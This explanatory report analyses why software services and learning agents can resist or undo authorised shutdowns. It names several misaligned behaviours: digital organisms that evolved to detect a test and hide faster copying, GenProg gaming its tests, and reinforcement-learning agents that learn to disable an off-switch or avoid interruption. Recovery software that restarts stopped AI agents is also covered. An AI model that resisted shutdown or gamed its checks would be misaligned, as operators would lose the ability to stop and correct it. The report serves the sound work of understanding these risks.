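- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, meaning the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z.
- Δz, in the last term, is the difference between a variant's own trait and that of its successors. E stands for an average over all variants, so E(w Δz) is the average of these differences, with more weight on variants that leave more successors.

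In the first round of the model, the average of w × z is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The average fitness is 0.7 and the average trait is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10. The last term is zero because the copies are exact. The share with the routine therefore rises by 0.10/0.7 ≈ 0.143, from 50% to 64.3%. Odds of 1.8 to 1 give the same share.

Selection makes a trait more common if it covaries positively with fitness and rarer if it covaries negatively, as *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) explains. The rule doesn't require living things. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) cites Price's view that selection can act on collections of inanimate objects.

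Covariance doesn't identify causes, though. Suppose a third of the variants always restart, even when ordered to stop, a third check for stop orders at no cost, and a third have no restart routine. Ignoring stop orders gives no advantage over checking for them, but the share of variants that always restart rises from 33.3% to 39.1% in the first round because those without a restart routine are disappearing. It levels off at 50% when they have gone. Someone who saw only the rising share could easily conclude that termination selects for ignoring stop orders.

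The changes Netflix's engineers make belong to the last term of the equation. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) divides all change into selection and changes during transmission, with the second part including everything that isn't selection. Suppose a company has ten services, five of which restart automatically. It closes none of them during the year, but its engineers add a restart routine to a sixth. The covariance is zero because every service has the same fitness, so the last term accounts for the whole rise from 50% to 60% in the share that restart automatically. Random termination of instances within one group doesn't produce a covariance either, because they all run the same program.

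An outsider who sees a rising share of self-restarting services therefore can't tell whether selection or redesign caused it without a record of which services the company closed and which it changed. The difference matters because an engineer can add a check for stop orders in the same afternoon as the restart routine, while selection can only spread such a check once some variant already contains it.

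### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Blind selection does happen in software, in experiments with digital organisms. These are small programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors, called mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments, including one from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University about discarding variants with an unwanted trait.

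Ofria was studying how organisms cope with a high rate of mutation. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and so copied themselves faster, and he wanted to keep this advantage out of his results. He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system removed it.

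Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment, unlike the normal one, always gave the organisms the same inputs. The population now consisted of organisms that stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. They passed the test with a score of zero and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. The system tested only new mutants, so those that passed could multiply untested until another mutation occurred. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and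 removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

In the model above, discarding variants that ignore stop orders reversed the result. Ofria's experience suggests how that remedy could fail. If every test order had some feature that real orders lacked, the process would keep a variant that stopped only when the feature was present. If this variant survived crashes with probability 0.9, and one that obeys every order survived with probability 0.88, the first would again gain 9.5-fold on the second in 100 rounds, and all the services would still pass every test.

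The analogy depends on conditions that ordinary software lacks. Ofria's organisms mutated at random over many generations, but an engineer would have to deliberately write a rule for recognising tests, and her colleagues could read it. Fast copying also brought a large benefit outside the test, while the benefit of ignoring stop orders may be tiny. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often.

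Another of their examples is closer to ordinary software. GenProg is a program that repairs faulty code by making random changes, keeping the versions that pass the most tests and changing those again. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another project the score penalised heavy processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

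If a system like GenProg repaired services and scored them only on recovery from random terminations, a change that broke the handling of stop orders would not lower a service's score. The change would therefore spread or disappear by chance, or spread along with another change that improved recovery. Lehman and colleagues also report that better scoring or a ban on the offending behaviour eventually produced working repairs in all the GenProg cases.

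### Bacteria that outlast an antibiotic

The most thorough laboratory studies of repeated killing have used bacteria. Microbiologists distinguish tolerance, the ability to survive a limited period of antibiotic treatment, from resistance, the ability to keep growing while the antibiotic is present. In this part of the report, both words have those meanings and do not refer to fault tolerance or shutdown resistance.

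*Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations* (Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that repeatedly exposed the gut bacterium *E. coli* to high doses of ampicillin. The drug kills bacteria as they grow, so a dormant cell can outlast it. According to *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* (Camacho Mateu, Sireci and Muñoz, 2021), each treatment lasted three, five or eight hours, with two populations for each duration. The researchers then washed the drug away and let the survivors regrow in fresh medium for the rest of a 23-hour cycle, which they repeated at least eight to ten times.

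*Sleeping Through the Blitz* (Yong, 2014) reports that about one bacterium in 1,000 survived ampicillin treatment at first, and about one in ten did after ten cycles. Once they started growing, the bacteria were as sensitive to ampicillin as their ancestors, but they now stayed dormant for longer in fresh medium. Average dormancy was 3.5 hours after three-hour treatments, 5.1 hours after five-hour treatments and 10 hours after eight-hour treatments. The researchers restored the original versions of the six mutated genes and found that three caused the longer dormancy. It also protected the bacteria against norfloxacin, a different kind of antibiotic that the experiment had not exposed them to.

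So repeated killing selected for a defence that matched the timing of the killing, but not perfectly. Some cells stayed dormant far longer than any treatment lasted, losing time they could have spent growing. Camacho Mateu and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a computer model in which offspring differ more from their parents when the parents have long dormancy times. The result of selection depends on which variants arise as well as which survive.

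Chaos Monkey also runs on a timetable, a weekday window that totals 30 hours a week. If blind selection acted on services under that schedule, a variant that ran its spare instance only during the window would survive as well as one that ran it for all 168 hours of the week, at less than a fifth of the cost. But it would go down if its main instance failed at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Engineers know why the window exists, so they build for the whole week.

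Randomising the timing leaves no fixed schedule to adapt to, but a small increase in pressure may still produce a large change in what survives. In *When to wake up?*, Himeoka and Mitarai (2021) modelled bacteria exposed to antibiotics at random and found that the best length of dormancy can jump abruptly as exposure becomes more likely, longer or deadlier.

*Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance* (Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues, 2017), from the same laboratory, examines what happens when such treatment continues, using a lower dose of ampicillin and three strains of *E. coli*. Eleven of 14 cultures became resistant, meaning that stopping their growth took at least seven times the concentration needed for their ancestors. In the cultures followed cycle by cycle, most cells stayed dormant longer after three or four cycles, but resistance began to rise only after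 seven to 17.

To check whether tolerance had preceded resistance within the same bacterial lineage, the researchers sequenced the first resistant strain to establish itself in each population. Each strain carried both a resistance mutation and a tolerance mutation, and the latter had been present in earlier cycles. Restoring the original tolerance gene removed the long dormancy but not the resistance. In a separate trial, cultures that started out tolerant became resistant sooner than ordinary ones.

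Their explanation begins with the number of possible mutations. Changes in many different genes can lengthen dormancy, while high resistance to ampicillin comes mostly from changes in one short stretch of DNA, so tolerance usually turns up first. A formula for the chance that a new mutation establishes itself then shows why tolerance helps resistance to follow:

P = Σ μ N 2ᵗ [1 − (1 − S)^(2^(T−t))], summed over t from 0 to T − 1

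μ is the mutation rate, N is the number of cells when regrowth begins, and T is the number of generations before the next treatment. The population doubles each generation, so μN2ᵗ is the expected number of new mutants in generation t. A mutant from that generation has 2^(T−t) descendants by the next treatment. S is the probability that a given descendant survives that treatment, and the bracket is the probability that at least one does. For a mutant with eight descendants, the bracket is about 0.8% if S is one in 1,000 and about 57% if S is one in ten. Tolerance raises S, so fewer of the rare resistance mutations die out before they can spread. Levin-Reisman and colleagues calculated that without tolerance, the partial resistance they observed would have taken more than 100 cycles to become established.

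Even among bacteria, tolerance doesn't always lead to resistance. *Long-term evolution of antibiotic tolerance in Pseudomonas aeruginosa lung infections* examines samples from patients with cystic fibrosis, covering up to 40 years of evolution. In those samples, tolerance could be a step towards resistance, but the link was "not inevitable" and was hard to predict. Dosing can also affect which trait is selected. *Strategies to Combat Multidrug-Resistant and Persistent Infectious Diseases* recounts work from 1988 in which repeated high doses of penicillin selected for tolerant pneumococci, while low but sustained doses selected for resistant ones.

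These results are a poor guide to whether software that survives crashes will later resist shutdown, because the bacteria faced only one kind of threat. Tolerance and resistance are both defences against the same drug, which the researchers gave in order to kill. A service faces crashes, from which its owners want it to recover, and stop orders, which they want it to follow, and the two can reach it by different routes. The experiments had no equivalent of the command that deletes a group's record, so they can't show whether a service that gets better at surviving accidents becomes less likely to stop when ordered.

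Scale and inheritance differ too. A culture in Fridman's experiment could hold about a billion cells, each a possible source of mutations, and the survivors produced the next generation. A company has far fewer services, and when an instance is terminated, its replacement comes from a template, whatever the surviving instances are like.

The bacterial work suggests that ending the pressure may not undo its effects. *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* reports that persistence, in which only a small share of the cells survive by lying dormant, can rise 100-fold to 1,000-fold after two or three cycles of treatment. It then takes hundreds or thousands of generations to return to its original level, because a few dormant cells are very little burden to the population. An always-restart routine is also a small burden, so a company that stopped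 its random terminations would probably keep the routine until an engineer found and removed it.

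## How automatic recovery responds to an order to stop

Ordinary recovery software can restart a service after an authorised stop, even without blind selection. The software learns nothing and has no goals, and whether it undoes the stop depends mostly on which command the engineer gives.

### An agent service that pays refunds

Suppose the photograph company also uses AI agents to handle refunds. It runs five instances with one agent each, three in Virginia and two in Ireland. An agent takes a task from a queue, reads the customer's messages, decides what the company owes and pays it through the payment system. The company keeps the queue in a database outside the instances, so a task isn't lost if the instance working on it stops.

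Each region has its own Kubernetes installation. The desired count is three in Virginia and two in Ireland, and a control loop in each region maintains it. The company also keeps a master copy of these settings in Git, a system that stores files and their history. A second program compares the live settings with the master copy and, if they differ, changes the live settings to match. Argo CD, a tool for Kubernetes, can do this, but only if its users turn on an option called self-heal, as the company in this example has.

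One morning the agents start paying refunds to people who never asked for them. An engineer with authority over the service wants it to stop until someone finds the cause. The table shows what happens if she takes only one of five actions.

| Action | What comes back | What starts it | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one instance in Virginia | One new instance | Virginia's control loop | Lowering Virginia's count to two, in the live settings and the master copy |
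| Kill all five instances | Five new instances | Both control loops | Setting both counts to zero, in the live settings and the master copy |
| Set both live counts to zero | Five new instances | The second program restores the counts, then the control loops start instances | Changing the master copy as well, or turning self-heal off |
| Close Virginia, in the live settings and the master copy | Virginia's unfinished tasks, now in Ireland | Ireland's agents, which use the same queue | Removing the tasks from the queue, or closing Ireland too |
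| Revoke the agents' key to the payment system | The payments, if anyone issues a new key | Agents that retry unfinished tasks | Cancelling the tasks before issuing a new key |

The example is invented, but the behaviour of the control loops and the second program follows the documentation of real products.

### Killing instances

When an engineer kills an instance, the control loop in that region starts another. Chaos Monkey terminates instances to test for this response, so a company that does better in its drills will also restart a killed agent more reliably.

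Recovery software can require people to specify part of what they intend when they stop a machine. AWS's *TerminateInstanceInAutoScalingGroup* documents a command whose caller must state whether AWS should also lower the group's desired capacity. If the caller says yes, AWS doesn't start a replacement, and its sample log entry records that a user's request shrank the group from four instances to three. But this setting only controls the group's size. The engineer may need three healthy agents in Virginia again tomorrow, and the command has no option to keep this one off until she has looked at it. If she terminates the machine some other way, AWS starts a replacement without offering her the choice.

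After she kills all five, nothing runs for a short time, so the stop appears to have worked. Then both regions start replacements. The same thing would happen each time she killed them, because terminations don't change the record. Killing a control loop may not help either, since Kubernetes can run its control software so that another part takes over when a built-in loop fails.

The replacements puzzle customers. AWS's *Why did an EC2 instance that I terminated automatically re-launch?* lists four kinds of arrangement that could have launched the new instance, and advises customers to delete or cancel the responsible one. To find it, they search for the new instance's ID in one product after another, in the correct region. The page doesn't indicate how many people have this problem. Its remedy is drastic for someone who wanted only one instance off, because it permanently deletes the whole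 group.

An engineer who wants to examine a faulty instance can take it out of its group by changing its label. Kubernetes then starts a replacement and leaves the old instance running. This is convenient for a web server, which stops receiving requests once it leaves the group. But an agent that fetches its own tasks from a queue might keep working, leaving the company with six agents paying refunds instead of five.

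A demanding availability target leaves the loop little time to wait for a person to approve each replacement. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) give the example of a Google service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Failures of other services use up 26 of those minutes. The remaining 27 have to cover one complete outage and three that each affect a fifth of the service, equivalent to 1.6 complete outages, so each can last about 17 minutes. Detecting an outage takes two minutes and the engineer on call needs five to start work, which leaves ten to fix it. They therefore recommend automating the switch to a working copy. A company that follows this advice no longer involves the person who might have known why the instance ended.

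### Setting the count to zero

If the engineer sets both live counts to zero, the control loops enforce her order by shutting down all five instances, because they handle a count of zero like any other.

The trouble comes from other programs that write to the same record. In this example, the second program finds zero where the master copy has three and two, and restores the old counts. GitLab, a company that makes software for storing and releasing code, had this problem with a program that maintains its software on Kubernetes. People set counts to zero before making or restoring a backup, and the program set them back. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* describes a change that makes the program leave a group alone if someone has scaled it to zero. GitLab recorded the change as a fix. The exception covers only zero, so the program would presumably still restore the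 count if someone lowered it from three to one.

An autoscaler, a program that changes the size of a group to match its load, may also write to the record of the desired count. The one described in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* periodically adjusts that count according to measurements such as processor use. According to GitLab's description of its fix, setting the count to zero can switch this autoscaler off, a convention that works as long as only people set a count to zero.

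Companies also like to shut down idle services, because idle machines cost money. In an example from Kubernetes (2026), an autoscaler runs one instance for every 30 tasks waiting in a queue, up to a maximum of ten. It can reduce the count to zero when the queue is empty, and it raises the count when tasks arrive. A zero in the record can therefore mean either that someone has stopped the service or that it has no work.

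Custom Pod Autoscaler's *Scaling To and From Zero* describes software that uses a setting chosen in advance to determine how it treats a count of zero. If the group's minimum size is above zero, a count of zero means that someone has turned scaling off, and the software leaves the group alone. If the minimum is zero, the software may raise the count again. Suppose the refund service used such an autoscaler with a minimum of zero and a rule of one instance for every 30 tasks. If 150 refund requests were waiting when the engineer set the count to zero, the autoscaler would start five agents.

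She could instead delete the agents' settings from the master copy in Git and expect the second program to remove the agents. Argo CD can be set to remove anything deleted from Git, but by default it won't do this when nothing is left there. The rule protects a service when someone empties the master copy by mistake, but it also blocks an engineer who empties it on purpose, unless she has turned on another option that allows it. The rule probably prevents far more accidents than authorised stops, but in her case it is shutdown resistance.

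### Closing one region

Suppose she finds that only the Virginia agents are running a faulty version, and sets their count to zero in both the live settings and the master copy. Ireland's two agents then take over Virginia's tasks from the shared queue. This is a good result because agents that work properly now decide the refunds.

But suppose the agents are fine and an intruder has put 150 false refund requests into the queue. Closing Virginia then only moves the payments to Ireland. Ireland's two agents issue them more slowly, but if Ireland has an autoscaler that runs one agent for every 30 tasks, it raises the count to five, as many as the company was running before the closure. Netflix rehearses a similar shift between regions in its Chaos Kong exercises.

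A smaller version of this problem can occur within one AWS region. AWS tries to spread a group evenly over several data centres, and according to its *Control which Auto Scaling instances terminate during scale in*, it corrects an uneven group by starting instances where there are fewest and terminating others elsewhere. Suppose a group has two instances in each of two data centres. An engineer terminates both instances in one of them and correctly asks AWS to lower the desired capacity from four to two. The group now has the right number of instances, but they are all in one data centre, so AWS may start a new one in the data centre she emptied and terminate one in the other. To prevent this, she has to remove the emptied data centre from the group's list of enabled locations.

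### Revoking credentials

Credentials are keys that prove a program is allowed to use another system. If the engineer revokes the agents' key to the payment system, their payments stop at once, including those from any copy she has forgotten, such as an agent she isolated for examination. The control loops have nothing to correct, because all five instances are still running.

However, the tasks are still in the queue. If a colleague issues a new key, or a program renews keys automatically, the agents can resume the same refunds. The agents may also hold keys to other systems. An agent that can't pay a refund might send the customer a voucher instead, so the engineer has to know every system through which the agents can do harm.

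She could also revoke the control software's permission to start instances. The agents already running would continue until she killed them, but nothing would replace them. This works even if she doesn't know which program keeps changing the desired count. But any other service that relies on the same software would also lose its automatic recovery, so an ordinary crash at 3 a.m. could cause an outage.

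### Software that can only crash

Control loops respond in the same way no matter how an instance ended. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed writing programs on the same principle. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by running its crash recovery procedure.

"Crash-Only Software" argues that every program will crash sometimes and must be able to recover, so an orderly shutdown is a second way to stop it that adds code and possible errors. An orderly shutdown can also be slower. In an informal comparison, rebooting Windows XP took 61 seconds with an orderly shutdown and 48 seconds with a crash, and a version of Linux took 104 and 75 seconds. No important data was lost in either case.

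Crash-only programs gain reliability mainly because their recovery code runs at every start. In most software, recovery code seldom runs and is hard to test, so its errors stay hidden until a real failure. Netflix caused failures every day for the same reason. Recovery in a crash-only program is also so quick that a supervising program can restart a component that may be failing without first confirming the fault. An early prototype by Candea and Fox completed 78% more requests under injected faults than a version without such restarts. This figure comes from one system under test conditions, and Candea and Fox expected crash-only programs to handle less work when nothing was failing.

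Crash-only design also makes a component easier to stop. The off switch is outside the component and uses none of its code. It may be the machine's power switch or an operating-system command that kills the program. Because a crash-only program has no shutdown procedure, it can't freeze halfway through one as an ordinary program can. An AI agent built this way would have no opportunity to delay its own termination.

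A crash-only component loses the reason it was stopped. A shutdown procedure would give it time to record that someone ordered the stop, and it could check that record when it next starts. Without that procedure, it resumes its unfinished work each time it starts. Candea and Fox deliberately turn every detected failure into a crash so that components need to recover from only one kind of failure, but an authorised stop then looks like that kind of failure too. The order can survive only in a record outside the component, such as the desired state, and whatever restarts the component has to read that record first.

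### Tasks that resume after someone ends them

In a crash-only system, each request carries all the information needed to process it, so a new instance can continue where the previous one left off. Candea and Fox were thinking of websites, where most requests take little time, so resuming one does little to undo a stop. But an AI agent may work on one task for hours, and software that saves the agent's progress can resume the task long after someone meant to end it.

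Suppose an agent's task is to pay 400 refunds, and the software saves its progress after every 50. An engineer kills the instance just after the 170th payment. After a slight delay, a new instance takes the task from the queue, finds 150 payments recorded as complete and starts with number 151. It pays 20 customers a second time and then pays the remaining 230.

Double payments are a known problem in such systems. Candea and Fox mention one solution, which is to number the operations so that the payment system can recognise and ignore repeated requests. This would save the company the 20 extra refunds, but the other 230 would still go out, because making recovery more accurate doesn't make a task more likely to stay stopped.

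The standard way to run work that should end in Kubernetes is a Job. A Job's desired state is completion of the work, so the control loop starts a new instance if one ends too early. Progress saved on disk can survive even if a whole machine fails, because Kubernetes can attach the instance's storage to its replacement on another machine.

Recovery can even undo a stop that the agent has obeyed. Suppose the engineer messages the agent to stop paying refunds, and it stops and waits. The message exists only in the instance's memory. An hour later the instance crashes for an unrelated reason, and its replacement starts from progress saved before the message arrived. Nobody has reversed the order, but the replacement has no record of it, so it resumes the payments as it would after a power cut. This case follows from how saved progress works, and no study appears to have counted how often it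 happens. The software could avoid it by saving the order with the progress, or by marking the task as cancelled in the queue.

Some unwanted tasks would end without an order to stop, because a crash-only system limits how long each request can take and how many times it can be retried. But a refund task that normally takes six hours needs a limit of more than six hours, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

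### Components that nobody depends on

People, as well as software, can prevent a shutdown, and fault tolerance gives them less reason to. Treynor and colleagues call a component a critical dependency if its failure makes the service that uses it fail too. Their rule of thumb is that such a component should be ten times as reliable as the service. If the service's target is 99.99% availability, the component's should be 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

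Suppose an engineer suspects that a critical component is leaking data and wants to turn it off for an hour. That hour would use up more than eleven years of the component's downtime allowance and exceed the 53 minutes a year allowed to the service. At Google, a service that has used up its allowance normally releases no new features until it has regained some. The service's owners therefore have good reason to ask the engineer to wait until she is sure of the leak.

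If a service can run without a component, an operator can turn that component off on suspicion alone, because a mistake would do little harm. Treynor and colleagues recommend making as many components as possible noncritical so that developers can take more risks with them. This also makes the components easier to stop. In the refund service, nobody will object if the operator shuts down one of the five agents for an afternoon, provided the other four can do the work.

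Google's experience with Chubby shows how a service can lose this advantage. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) says that Chubby provides reliable storage for small amounts of data, as well as locks, which let only one program at a time do a particular job. Several copies of Chubby each served tens of thousands of other programs at once.

The global version of Chubby ran in several regions and failed so rarely that other teams assumed it would always be available and built services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways users could see. Google's *Service Level Objectives* concludes that people rely on the performance a service actually delivers, whatever its owners have promised.

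Google responded by taking Chubby down on purpose. If real failures haven't brought its availability below the target in a quarter, engineers cause an outage. If the target were 99.99%, for example, Chubby could be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. A team that has made its service depend on Chubby without good reason discovers the mistake soon afterwards, while it still remembers the change.

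Once teams have removed those dependencies, Google can stop Chubby for a while with much less harm. The company doesn't report how many dependencies it found or how far later outages shrank. The planned outages also end on schedule, so they test whether other services can manage without Chubby, not whether Chubby would stay down if someone ordered a shutdown.

Chubby's spare copies meant that losing any one copy did little harm, but they also made the service so reliable that other programs came to depend on it. A component is easier to stop when the programs that use it can run without it. Making the component more reliable can make it harder to stop, because outages no longer reveal which programs can't run without it.

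### What a lasting stop requires

An engineer can easily stop any single instance of the refund service, but killing instances never stops the service for long. To keep it stopped, the engineer has to set the instance counts for Virginia and Ireland to zero, change the master copy, and switch off the autoscaler if there is one.

To end the agents' activity, she also has to cancel the queued tasks, or the payments will resume when the service comes back. That makes five steps. None of them is difficult, but random terminations don't give her practice in any of them. If she has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, she has about a 77% chance of getting all five right (0.95⁵). If the company had run a single agent on one machine, with no recovery software and no saved tasks, she could have stopped it by turning off the machine.

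## What a learning agent infers from being interrupted

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn from being stopped, unlike the control loops that restart the refund agents. It can do so because a stop usually reduces its reward and some of its actions may make stops less likely. Researchers have studied this mostly in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans where an agent moves between adjacent square cells.

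### The corridor and the button

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the off-switch environment, a gridworld built at the AI company DeepMind. An agent has to walk through a warehouse to a goal. The short path runs through a narrow corridor, where people often need to turn the agent off so that it doesn't bump into other workers. One cell in the corridor represents this interruption. When the agent enters it, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck there until the end of the episode (one attempt at the task). The agent can disable this interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere on the floor, but that makes its path longer.

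The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point at every step, including steps it spends stuck. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the short path takes n steps and the detour to the button adds k.

- Without the button, the agent scores 50 − n half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −25 − n/2.
- With the button, it always scores 50 − n − k.

Pressing the button is therefore worthwhile when k is less than 75 − n/2. If the short path takes 10 steps, this means any detour of fewer than 70 steps. The reward function has no term for the button or for staying switched on. The incentive arises entirely because a stuck agent fails to reach the goal and keeps losing points.

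If the cell halts the agent with probability p instead of 50%, the same calculation gives k < p(150 − n). With a 1% chance and a 10-step path, only a one-step detour increases the agent's expected reward. So the agent has little reason to avoid rare interruptions if it has to press the button again in every episode. But an agent that could disable its off switch permanently would get the small benefit of avoiding interruption every time it ran.

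Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. They scored it on a measure it couldn't observe, which counted only uninterrupted episodes. Pressing the button in those episodes just wastes steps.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, training each for a million steps. A2C learned to press a button that disabled the interruption, and Rainbow ignored the button. Both used small neural networks with two layers of 100 nodes, so the result is now mainly historical. It shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to prevent its own interruption, but not how often today's agents do.

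An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without touching its stop button. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. This gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort boxes, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important. The robot still obeys every order to stop, but it has learned to avoid the work that people interrupt.

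### Learning as if interruptions would never happen again

Orseau and Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2016. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, so that it is no longer an event in the world from which the agent learns. The probability that the agent takes action a then becomes

θ I π_INT(a) + (1 − θ I) π(a)

- π is the agent's own policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
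- π_INT is the policy that replaces it during an interruption, such as standing still.
- I depends on the situation. It might be 1 when an operator has pressed a button or sent a digitally signed message, and 0 otherwise.
- θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect when I is 1. It rises towards 1 during training.

The signed message matters because the designers choose who may interrupt the agent and how. Orseau and Armstrong did not intend for just anyone to be able to stop it at any time.

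A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not teach it to seek or avoid interruption. Formally, the agent's own policy π must approach the best policy for the task without interruptions, even though people interrupted the agent as it learned. This means that V* − V must approach zero, where V* is the future reward under the best policy and V is the future reward under π, both calculated from the situations the interrupted agent actually reached. This convergence must be possible whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever they make the agent do.

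An agent that maximises its reward while expecting interruptions can fail this test. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or move back and forth between two states and earn 1 per step. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If at least half of the agent's visits to the second state end in an interruption that earns it nothing, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the agent stays where it is and nobody interrupts it.

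Whether an agent learns to do this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the total future reward they expect from taking action a in state s. After each step they replace the old value with a mixture of old and new:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

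The reward just received is r, and the new state is s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new information gets, and γ sets how much future reward counts. Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the actions a′ available in the new state. Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

Suppose that, from the corridor cell, walking on is worth 40 points and being held is worth −20, and that interruptions occur half the time. The step into the cell loses 1 point, and γ is 1. Q-learning values that step at 39 whether or not an interruption follows. Sarsa values it at 9, the average of 39 and −21. If the detour to the button is worth 35, a Sarsa agent takes it and a Q-learning agent walks into the corridor.

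Orseau and Armstrong's proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible requires a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. An operator who always interrupted the agent in the same place would prevent that, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to stay below 1 during training. The schedule θ = 1 − c/log t satisfies the proof, where t counts the steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. After a million steps, the agent would still carry on through about 7% of interruptions with c = 1, and about 0.7% with c = 0.1. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such slow schedules protect against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice.

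Sarsa needs a small change to gain the property. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption makes the agent take a different one.

Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicted. But Leike and colleagues first had to change the program to record the action a halted agent actually took, "up", instead of the one it had proposed, "left". Safe interruptibility can therefore depend on which action the program records, a detail nobody would notice by watching the agent.

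Safe interruptibility also does not protect the off switch. If the button lay on the short path, the agent would step on it, because it has no reason to walk around it.

### Agents that learn from each other's interruptions

AI-run services may use several agents at once, and one agent can then learn from another's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake. Bob, in the car behind, never takes over. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. When Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore gains by driving too close, since the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose to the delay. Adam's car still obeys him, but on a snowy road he may not dare to brake.

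The example is a thought experiment, but it shows a weakness in testing agents one at a time. Even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own, the two cars together could still learn to keep Adam from braking.

The difficulty arises when agents observe only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but chooses 0 in 10% of rounds to explore, so choosing 0 earns the first agent 0.1 points on average. If an operator forces the second agent to choose 1 in half the rounds, that average falls to 0.05. The first agent can't tell that an interruption is responsible, so it learns that choosing 0 has become worse.

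Q-learning avoids this problem if every agent can see what all the others do, because each agent then learns the value of the whole combination of actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, so many systems let each agent learn only about its own actions.

For systems with several learning agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues add a signal that tells every agent whether an operator interrupted any of them during a step. The training software discards all experience from interrupted steps. The researchers prove that the remaining experience is the same, on average, as it would have been without interruptions.

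This remedy discards more steps as the team grows. If each of five agents independently has a 10% chance of being interrupted at each step, the software keeps 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the steps. With 100 agents, it keeps about 0.003%.

The proof also requires that interruptions don't depend on how an action turns out. But engineers often stop an agent because of a result they have just seen. Suppose a refund tool pays the wrong customer once in every 20 uses, and an engineer interrupts the agent each time. If the software discards the record of the wrong payment along with the interruption, the remaining data contain only correct payments, and the agent learns that the tool never fails. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that selectively removing experience can distort learning in this way.

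### Why chaos training needs the opposite

Chaos training, which means training an agent with injected crashes, is useful only if the agent learns from the crashes. If the software discarded every experience that involved a crash, the agent would learn only how to work when nothing fails.

Another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds shows how ignoring a disruption can hurt an agent's performance. The agent can walk to a gold coin worth 50 points and drink whisky on the way for an extra 5. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used its usual Q-learning rule, but learned to avoid it with a Sarsa rule. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will follow it with the best possible next move, which a drunk agent usually can't do. This same assumption made Rainbow leave the off switch alone, so an engineer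 who chooses Q-learning to make an agent indifferent to interruptions may also get one that prepares badly for its own malfunctions.

Q-learning isn't affected by an interruption that replaces the agent's own action, but it does learn from changes in the agent's environment. When the engineer shuts down the leaking instance of the picture service, she changes the number of working instances without interrupting the agent that earns points for them. The agent can then learn by ordinary Q-learning that restarting an instance brings the points back. Safe interruptibility protects orders given to the agent itself, but not orders about the machines it manages.

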